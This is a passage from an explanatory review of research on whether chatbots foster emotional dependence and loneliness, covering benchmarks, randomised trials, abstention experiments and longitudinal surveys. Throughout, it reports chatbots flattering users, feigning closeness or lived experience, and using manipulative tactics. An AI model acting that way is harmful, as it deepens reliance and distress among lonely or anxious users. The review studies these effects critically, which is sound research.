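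Hooks were the hardest to judge consistently. GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of replies, while Claude found them in 49.3%. When people labelled 20 of these replies, they agreed with each other 95% of the time, with Claude 82.5% and with GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, not far above the roughly 48% expected by chance. Claude's lower figure is therefore more believable, although the sample is tiny and the researchers had refined their instructions using Claude's verdicts. Rewording a user's message without changing its meaning also reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons. A difference of a few points between two models' hook rates means very little, but a difference of 50 points is hard to attribute to the judge.

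INTIMA originally relied on a single judge too. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused its ten measures with three model judges, each rating a behaviour as low, medium or high. All three ratings differed from one another in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected by chance. This suggests that INTIMA's labels are not arbitrary, though it doesn't prove the ratings correct, since the models may make the same mistakes.

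### From a violation to a dependent user

A violation marks a behaviour that researchers associate with risk. The people who wrote the WildChat messages never saw the replies that Huang and colleagues scored, so nobody knows whether those replies would have kept them talking, brought them back or made them dependent. The link between breaking a rule and harm is much more plausible for some rules than others. A chatbot probably won't harm users by writing "gonna", but it could do real damage by telling an isolated user that it understands them better than their family does.

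AI laboratories published studies in 2026 that examine users more directly. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found severe reliance far less often than EUDAIMONIA finds violations. The results don't conflict, because Anthropic looked for signs of reliance in ordinary use of every kind, whereas EUDAIMONIA scores the chatbot's conduct on messages selected to provoke violations. Google DeepMind tested for over-reliance in a five-day experiment on chatbot memory.

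Akbulut, who led that trial, is also the first author of *Evaluating language models for harmful manipulation* (2026), which Huang and colleagues cite as evidence that chatbots can use manipulative tactics. The HumaneBench results suggest that being able to manipulate someone is different from doing so unprompted, so a useful evaluation would report the two separately. Laboratories have an interest in how their own products score, so it helps that outsiders can rerun EUDAIMONIA on any model they can access.

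*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes connecting a chatbot's behaviour with its longer-term effects by contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation and testing whether repeated exchanges deepen their reliance. It also recommends rerunning the same scenarios after each model update, which could catch a change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release.

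### Which triggers the tests cover

These benchmarks cover loneliness better than uncertainty or mental effort. DarkBench includes prompts that ask the chatbot to be a friend, all of INTIMA is about companionship, and most of EUDAIMONIA's rules concern false closeness or a false impression that the chatbot is human.

EUDAIMONIA only partly covers uncertainty. It tests whether a chatbot goes along with a user's mistaken belief, but its first filter discarded requests for information, so it would probably have dropped the man's question about his mole. Even if his first question had passed, the filter would probably have rejected his asking again in the longer conversations, because it rejected about 90% of second messages, mostly as information-seeking. The benchmark therefore misses the repetition that clinicians worry about in reassurance-seeking. A chatbot could calm the same fear forty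 times without breaking any of the benchmark's rules, as long as each answer was accurate and free of flattery.

The audits and benchmarks barely cover mental effort. EUDAIMONIA's filters removed homework, programming, writing and editing, the tasks people hand over to save themselves work, so it would not penalize a chatbot that wrote every paragraph for a student who had said she wanted to learn. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites deskilling and over-reliance among the reasons for building a new set of multi-turn tests. A test of how chatbots respond to mental effort would need to give the model the user's goal as well as the request.

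## Whether exposure causes dependence: randomised experiments

Only an experiment on people can show whether a chatbot's replies make users dependent, because benchmarks score just the replies. Researchers must assign the chatbots at random. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the warmest chatbot might already have been lonelier or quicker to form attachments, which could explain any later difference. The chatbots should also differ in only one behaviour, so that the warmer one isn't also more accurate, for example.

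The experiment also has to last for weeks. Researchers would measure how much people like the chatbot separately from how much they want to use it, record distress when access ends, test how well people manage without it, and see whether they come back once nobody pays or reminds them. A comparison group that has no chatbot, or only one conversation with one, shows which changes would have happened anyway.

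An experiment's conclusions depend on what the researchers randomise. They can vary the chatbot's manner to test whether it creates attachment, or vary access to test how having a chatbot affects people. If participants choose how long to chat, a link between long chats and loneliness doesn't show whether the chats caused the loneliness.

### A dial for relationship-seeking

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about a chatbot's manner. They used a steering vector, which works like a dial inside the model. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that recalculate them. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and added one more list of numbers, v, at the 31st layer:

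new activations = old activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, with jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of caring about the user. At −1 it is cold and formal. To find v, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each pair containing a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

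Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked a chatbot to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, chatbots following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, chatbots seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

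However, the dial also changed sycophancy, which rose on a standard test from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ, but people with a warm chatbot probably still got more agreement as well, so the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, recruited to be representative of the UK population, signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to discuss British policy. For half the participants, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

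### What a month of warmth did

The table compares people at the two positive settings with people at the two negative ones, in points on 100-point scales.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (compatible with no difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
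| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | +2.71 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The enjoyment figures are averages over the month, during which the warm chatbots' advantage shrank. After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later.

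Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm chatbots. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, participants came to feel less connected and less understood, especially with the warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a good friendship, in which mutual understanding grows.

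People's wish for future AI companionship increased only after repeated exposure. A month after a single session, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were no more likely to want an AI companion than people who had talked to a cold one. Talking about emotional matters for four weeks raised the wish by 7.5 points compared with talking about policy, a larger effect than the chatbot's manner had.

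The chatbot's memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, people felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered them. Warmth may already provide some of the sense of personalisation that memory would add. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised.

None of this improved participants' emotional or social health, which the researchers scored using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold chatbots was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04, which could easily be chance. Margins this narrow make a sizeable average benefit or harm unlikely over four weeks. The warm chatbots left people in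 a slightly better mood immediately after each conversation, but that advantage shrank too.

People who discussed their emotions ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, though. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotions were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were somewhat better off. The researchers suggest that people might have gained more by talking about something other than their emotions. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short trial, so the comparison with the one-session group is weaker evidence.

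### The most attractive dose

Enjoyment, separation distress and the wish for future companionship, all signs of attachment, peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. People who like a chatbot that makes jokes may be uncomfortable with one that claims to have had a childhood.

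A developer could keep people wanting the product without making the chatbot very affectionate. The researchers sent 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, roughly halfway between the unaltered Llama and the most attractive setting.

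The trend depends on one automated judge and does not show why the models became warmer. Training on approval, deliberate styling and customer demand could each have contributed. The warming trend may not have continued since 2025. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra, for example, broke fewer of EUDAIMONIA's rules than older models did.

### The 23% who wanted more and liked less

Averages cannot show whether the same people both enjoyed the chatbot less and became more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant: a liking trend from daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and a wanting trend from weekly separation distress. They then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

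| Liking | Wanting | Researchers' interpretation | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Growing engagement | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | Losing interest | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | Healthy satisfaction | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | Signs of dependency forming | 23.0% |

They then asked whether warm chatbots made the combination of falling liking and rising wanting more common, and found an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio cannot be read directly as a change in risk. The conversion needs a starting risk. A figure of 21% for people with cold chatbots fits both the overall 23% and the published result:

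- The odds with a cold chatbot are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
- The odds with a warm chatbot are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
- The risk with a warm chatbot is 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%.
- The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, though the "harm" here is a pattern in questionnaire answers. The figure was 11 for people who discussed their emotions with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

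Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants. Overall, wanting rose in 68% and liking fell in 41%, so 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both if the two trends were unrelated. Because the observed figure is lower, the trial did not find a distinct group in whom wanting had separated from liking. The categories also record only the direction of a trend, so a tiny decline in liking counts the same as a large one. The wanting trend is based on at most four weekly answers to a single question, so one unusual week could move someone into a different category.

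This objection doesn't undermine the comparison between warm and cold chatbots, because noisy categories should affect both groups alike. But the comparison adds little to the averages, since liking fell for the warm chatbots and rose for the cold ones, which by itself would put more users of warm chatbots in the falling-liking categories. The statistical evidence is also weak. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, which is the usual threshold. The evidence was stronger for the combination of warmth and emotional topics, with a p-value of 0.002.

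Also, the figure of 23 comes from a comparison with a chatbot that the researchers had made colder than normal. It does not apply to a user choosing between an ordinary assistant and a slightly warmer one, because those two differ less.

### Saying goodbye, and being paid to return

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Both options paid the same, but saying goodbye took longer. 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. They had reported an average of 66 points of separation distress, compared with 36 among the others.

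On this test, the warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly on average. Goodbyes were most common at moderately warm settings, as the theory predicts, but were also fairly common at the coldest one. People had mixed feelings about saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot, and 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at any other setting. The average may hide a real effect of moderate warmth, but this test was the trial's main check on self-reports, and it did not clearly confirm them.

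People who had talked to the chatbot for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once. That fits growing attachment, but again the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. A month of contact may also make leaving abruptly feel ruder.

Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so returning the next day doesn't show that they wanted to talk to the chatbot, and nobody tested whether they could have cut down. Payment may also have affected their answers about sadness, because when the conversations ended, they also lost paid work that 93% of them said they enjoyed. This could help explain why sadness rose in every group in the final week, but it cannot explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder than people with cold ones, because the pay was the same. The trial is good evidence that warmth increases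 users' stated wish for more contact, but much weaker evidence of dependence.

### The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their questionnaire was closer to the definition of emotional dependence, as it covered distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. They also measured loneliness, time with other people and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

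The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups.

| Version of ChatGPT | Kind of conversation |
|---|---|
| Text only | Any subject the participant chose |
| A voice with a neutral, professional manner | A set personal subject each day, such as what they were grateful for |
| A more expressive and emotionally engaging voice | A set non-personal subject each day, such as how history shaped technology |

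A first version of the paper, released in March 2025, reported several differences between the groups, including that people who used either voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These estimates adjusted for how long each person chatted per day, which can bias the comparison because the version of ChatGPT also affected chat time. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.2. A text user who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, and comparing them with an ordinary voice user who chatted for as long could make the voice look safer than it was.

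The current version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, although the conditions did change the conversations themselves. This does not prove that an expressive voice is harmless, because each of the nine groups had only about 109 people, most participants did little more than the required five minutes, and average dependence scores began near the bottom of the scale.

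The result is compatible with that of Kirk and colleagues, who found an average difference of only about six points in a hundred. The MIT trial could easily have missed a difference that small, because it had about half as many participants and compared more similar chatbots. Its participants all used some form of ChatGPT, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots that ranged from cold to affectionate.

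The current version still includes the finding that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the March version, those with more daily use ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use.

This finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the trial did not randomise how long participants used the chatbot. Suppose two women start the month equally lonely. In the second week, one of them separates from her partner, talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night, and finishes the month lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for the separation, so the analysis would associate her loneliness with her long chats. The chatbot might have made her loneliness worse, eased it slightly or had no effect. The link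 between longer use and problematic use is also partly circular, since the problematic-use scale is meant to detect excessive use.

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks, and so did time with other people, but the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

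### Fourteen days without an AI assistant

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of taking chatbots away from people who already used them. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

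For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect that would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

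The fourteen-day group also felt more socially supported than the one-day group and, in short daily surveys, reported interacting with more people in person. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, although the average difference across the whole period could have been due to chance. Hours of work, mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably, so the effect seems confined to people's social lives.

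Participants' own accounts suggest how this could happen. Some asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Similarly, the man with the changed mole might show it to a friend, and the student might ask a classmate how to link two paragraphs. Both would get some company without looking for it. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described turning to people in this way, and 19% described seeking more contact in general. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which could come from spending less time at any screen. The largest group, 42%, noticed little or no change.

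If this explanation is right, an assistant can reduce contact between people by giving good answers to questions that users would otherwise have asked someone else, even if it isn't warm and has no features designed to keep people using it. This effect would be unintended, and changing the chatbot's tone would do little to reduce it.

The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and people who make a sacrifice may expect to benefit from it. The researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly to reduce this problem. People who complied for fourteen days earned an $80 bonus, while those who complied for one day earned $5.71. The final survey was completed by 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the control group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the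 comparison would be biased. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, but that corrects only for differences they measured.

People's usual daily time with AI made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. This is weak evidence against a causal explanation of the MIT correlation, because if long daily use made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. They may have built more of their routines around it, though early adopters could also differ in other ways.

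The experiment provides less evidence about dependence. Of the 306 people asked to stop for two weeks, 214 completed the final survey and had kept to the ban throughout, so stopping was possible for most. But everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who found the idea unbearable would have declined, so recruitment probably excluded the most dependent users.

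### Return visits once the study is over

Continued use after payment stops is a better sign that people want to use a chatbot than a rating on a scale. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. In a planned follow-up four weeks later, they asked whether people had carried on.

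The researchers predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and De Freitas notes that the games turned out to be more so. Similarly, very few of the UBC students kept chatting with Sam when they no longer had to. Word games are a demanding comparison, because a new puzzle every day gives people a reason to return. But the result counts against the idea that using a companion app for three weeks will make an average adult dependent on it.

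Replika did not change loneliness or social health overall either. Midway through, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to than the games group, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The chatbot may have increased this wish, but the difference had disappeared by day 21, so it is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks provide a test of the reverse, whether less exposure leads to less use later. Two weeks after the break, Zhao and colleagues found that these people reported less AI use than the control group. Among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, however, the groups did not differ reliably in the number of messages they sent or the time they spent. Either the break changed how people saw their use more than it changed the use itself, or too few people shared records to detect a modest reduction.

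### Uncertainty, effort and loneliness compared

The three large trials barely test whether reassuring uncertain users makes them dependent. Kirk's participants chose from a menu of topics and discussed a new one each day, so they didn't repeatedly seek reassurance about the same fear. The MIT team varied only the chatbot's voice and the topics of conversation. Zhao and colleagues removed everything an assistant provides, so their trial can't isolate the effect of reassurance.

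In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, so this trial separates agreement from warmth better than Kirk's did, at least for personal advice.

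People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood effortlessly by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The trial did not test whether participants became worse at making decisions alone or whether they kept using the chatbot afterwards.

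The abstention experiment is the most relevant of the three to mental effort because its participants mostly used AI for tasks. Two weeks after the break, those who had given up AI for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group. This is a little puzzling because neither difference was significant when the break ended. Feeling more competent also doesn't show that they were more skilled. Working hours did not change, but people may have produced less in the same time. The persistence experiments tested performance without AI, but only after a single session.

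The experiments cover loneliness better than uncertainty or mental effort. Kirk's trial shows that a chatbot's warmth can make users want more of it without improving their social health. This fits other experiments, which found that a single chat brought only short-lived relief. Kirk's participants were a cross-section of the public, so the trial does not show how lonely people in particular respond. The MIT trial also did not single out lonely people when it assigned the conditions.

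Guingrich and Graziano found that people who were lonelier at the start were no more likely to see Replika as humanlike. People who said at the start that they wanted company or support "right now" were more likely to, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. If that wish also makes people more susceptible to a warm chatbot, a general loneliness questionnaire may fail to identify susceptible people who have plenty of friends but nobody to talk to at one in the morning.

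## Use over months, and the dispute over addiction

In the longest experiment, researchers assigned people a chatbot for about a month. Habits can take longer to form or fade, so researchers have also surveyed the same people repeatedly over a year. These surveys can show which change came first, but they lack random assignment.

### Two equations for two explanations

A single survey can't tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use or the use led to loneliness. Repeated surveys can partly separate the two. The usual method, a cross-lagged model, fits two equations to people's answers:

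loneliness at the next survey = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now + other influences

chatbot use at the next survey = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now + other influences

The number a measures how strongly earlier loneliness predicts later loneliness, and c measures the same for chatbot use. If d is positive, lonely people later use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. If b is positive, heavy users later feel lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict.

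Both b and d can be positive without producing a spiral. As an invented example, suppose a and c are 0.6, b and d are 0.1, and surveys take place every four months. If the woman awake at one in the morning is one unit lonelier than usual in January, she will use the chatbot 0.1 units more in May, and that extra use will add 0.01 units to her loneliness in September. The loneliness that carries over directly from January will add 0.36 units.

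The equations can be read as cause and effect only under strong assumptions. One is that nothing outside the model, such as a sister's move abroad, affects both loneliness and use. Another is that the interval between surveys matches how quickly the effect appears and how long it lasts. Relief that lasts one evening won't be detectable four months later, and a slow loss of friends might take several years to show.

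Lasting differences between people can also look like effects in a simple cross-lagged model. A shy man, for example, may be lonelier and chat more than average in every survey. A stricter version compares each person with their own baseline, testing whether unusually heavy use for that person comes before unusual loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a study with three surveys, tried such a model, but it did not converge on a solution. The study's simpler model gave mixed results. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely in one interval between surveys, but they also became more anxious about socialising, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

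### A year in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for effects in both directions. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times in twelve months. Half of the participants were in the United Kingdom and the rest were in the United States (28%), Canada (14%) and Australia (8%). Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, in the past four months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had.

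The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation, a single question | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection, a broader measure | Yes | No significant link |

Both measures suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question suggests that chatbots then make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being close to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. She expects any changes to be "relatively subtle".

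That is reasonable, but testing two measures also makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Fewer than half the participants (979) completed all four surveys. Average chatbot use also stayed about the same over the year, so loneliness and chatbot use probably did not strongly reinforce each other for most people.

The study does weaken one rival explanation, that major events such as breakups and house moves made people both lonelier and keener to use chatbots. The researchers asked about these events and found that people felt less connected after a breakup, but neither breakups nor other major events predicted more chatbot use. Smaller events, such as a friend gradually losing touch, could still have affected both loneliness and chatbot use.

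### Character.ai users, then and a year later

Folk and Dunn studied the general public, most of whom did not use chatbots socially. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.ai, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories.

Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with its chatbots, and 92.9% of those who shared their chats had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were probably fiction, since a user writing a love story with a chatbot may use the same words as one expressing real love for it.

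People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, and they disclosed more to them. Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. Among users as a whole, however, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, so why people use the app seems to matter more than how much they use it. People with few close contacts tended to feel worse, and the researchers found no sign that using chatbots for companionship weakened this link, as it might have if chatbots made up for missing friends.

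The headline of Stanford HAI's own account, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests that the chatbots cause the harm. A single survey can't establish that, because people who already feel worse may confide more in chatbots.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of the app's users for *Living with AI Companions*, then tried to survey them again about a year later. They reached only 439, mainly because many of the others had left the recruitment site. The table shows how strongly pairs of measures were associated, in standard deviations.

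| Earlier or suspected cause | Outcome | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use at the start | Intensity a year later | +0.43 |
| Intensity of use at the start | Companionship use a year later | +0.32 |
| Intensity of use at the start | Self-disclosure a year later | +0.28 |
| Intensity of use at the start | Wellbeing a year later, directly | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Intensity of use at the start | Wellbeing a year later, by way of continued intensive use | −0.03 |
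| Intensity of use a year later | Time with other people in person, same survey | −0.17 |

Heavy users mostly remained heavy users and came to use the chatbots more socially, regardless of why they had started using the app. But 108 of the 439 people, about a quarter, had stopped using it. Heavy users were less likely to stop, while people who had come mainly for companionship were as likely to stop as others.

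The links with wellbeing are tiny and don't show which came first. Wellbeing, continued use and time with other people were all measured in the second survey, so a user whose year went badly might have withdrawn from friends, felt worse and chatted more. The researchers' model allowed use to affect later wellbeing but had no equation for the reverse effect, the d in the pair above. It is still plausible that chatbots displace human company, because people in the randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues reported more contact with others after giving up AI. But chatbots can also encourage human contact. In another of Dunn's experiments, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

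### Who develops a problem

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked whether people's reasons for using AI could give early warning of problematic use. In 2024, a group of 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week study rated four motives for using AI: getting things done, entertainment, companionship and escape from stress. A year later they completed a scale of problematic use, which covers preoccupation, lost sleep, neglected tasks and hiding one's use from others.

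All four motives predicted higher scores. People who had expressed any wish for company or escape later scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than those who had expressed none. Frequency of use explained about a fifth of the link between wanting company and higher scores, while using AI to manage feelings and difficulties explained about three-quarters. Even for people who mainly wanted to get things done, this emotional use explained most of the link.

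This last finding is partly circular, though, because the original problematic-use scale includes an item on turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. The researchers also left out the two items closest to dependence, on distress when access ends and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey had similar items. And they measured problematic use only once, so some people may have had the problem before the researchers asked about their motives.

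Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use 14 months later, although people who were lonely at the end scored higher for problematic use. With 114 participants, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. In the original study, some participants had to talk to an AI about personal matters every day for five weeks. A year later, they did not score reliably higher than those who had carried on as usual.

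Averages can also hide people who benefit and become dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the persistence experiments, that sorted users of companion chatbots into profiles. These ranged from light, cautious users to "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher for problematic use. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. A company that measured only loneliness or only problematic use would miss either the harm or the benefit to the satisfied dependents.

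A survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found a similar division. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, particularly if they had little human contact, but among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Both studies measured people at only one point in time, so they can't show whether comfort turns into dependence or whether some people are comforted while others become dependent.

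### Counting serious reliance

Estimates of how common serious reliance is depend on what researchers count. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, combined an analysis of ChatGPT's logs with the 28-day trial. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, software searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues, so no employee had to read them, and 4,076 users answered questions such as whether they considered ChatGPT a friend.

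The two methods can miss different people. Software can detect affectionate language but not whether someone has tried and failed to use ChatGPT less. It might have missed Hailey, who kept asking whether her emails sounded aggressive, because she may not have used affectionate language. In a survey, researchers can ask about failed attempts to cut back, but they learn only about the people who choose to answer.

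Anthropic's figure for severe reliance is 1 in 2,500 conversations. In Suh's study, 7 of 114 participants scored above the midpoint for problematic use, and none had an average response as high as "somewhat agree". In the survey of young adults by Milton and colleagues, 74 of 290 said they felt dependent. These figures measure different things in different groups, so they are not estimates of the same rate.

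Weekly counts of users don't show whether a few people are lastingly dependent or many have brief episodes. Suppose 0.2% of a service's users show signs of serious reliance in any given week (an invented figure). Over a year, these could be the same 0.2% of users every week, or different people each week, adding up to about 10% of users. A company would have to follow the same accounts over time to tell which.

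### Three types of self-described addiction

Severe cases are rare in ordinary samples, so some researchers look for them in online discussions. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. The "genie" refers to getting exactly what one wants with very little effort, which the researchers consider the main attraction in all three types.

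| Type | Entries | What keeps people using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Living in stories they can direct, often with favourite characters |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A close or romantic bond, or free emotional support |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asking one question after another |

The remaining 110 entries did not clearly fit a type. Neuroscience News describes the third type as "obsessive, never-ending question-and-answer cycles". This resembles the reassurance loop, though curiosity could also keep someone asking. The third type's small share is weak evidence of how common compulsive questioning is, because people who check the same worry forty times may think of themselves as anxious and so never post about addiction.

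The two larger types also need different explanations. Loneliness fits the companion type well, but many people in the roleplay group wanted to escape their circumstances. Twenty-two entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. Some in this group had struggled with it before they found Character.ai, which then made the daydreams more vivid by replying.

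Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms. The most common, in 55% of these, was salience, meaning that chatbots dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour. Conflict with work, school or other activities appeared in 32%, relapse in 23%, and withdrawal, or distress when unable to chat, in 19%. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, no longer enjoyed old hobbies, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything other than chatting.

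Shen and colleagues searched for posts using words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only those in which people said they had such a problem. The posts therefore show what the problem can look like, but not how often it occurs or whether the chatbot caused it.

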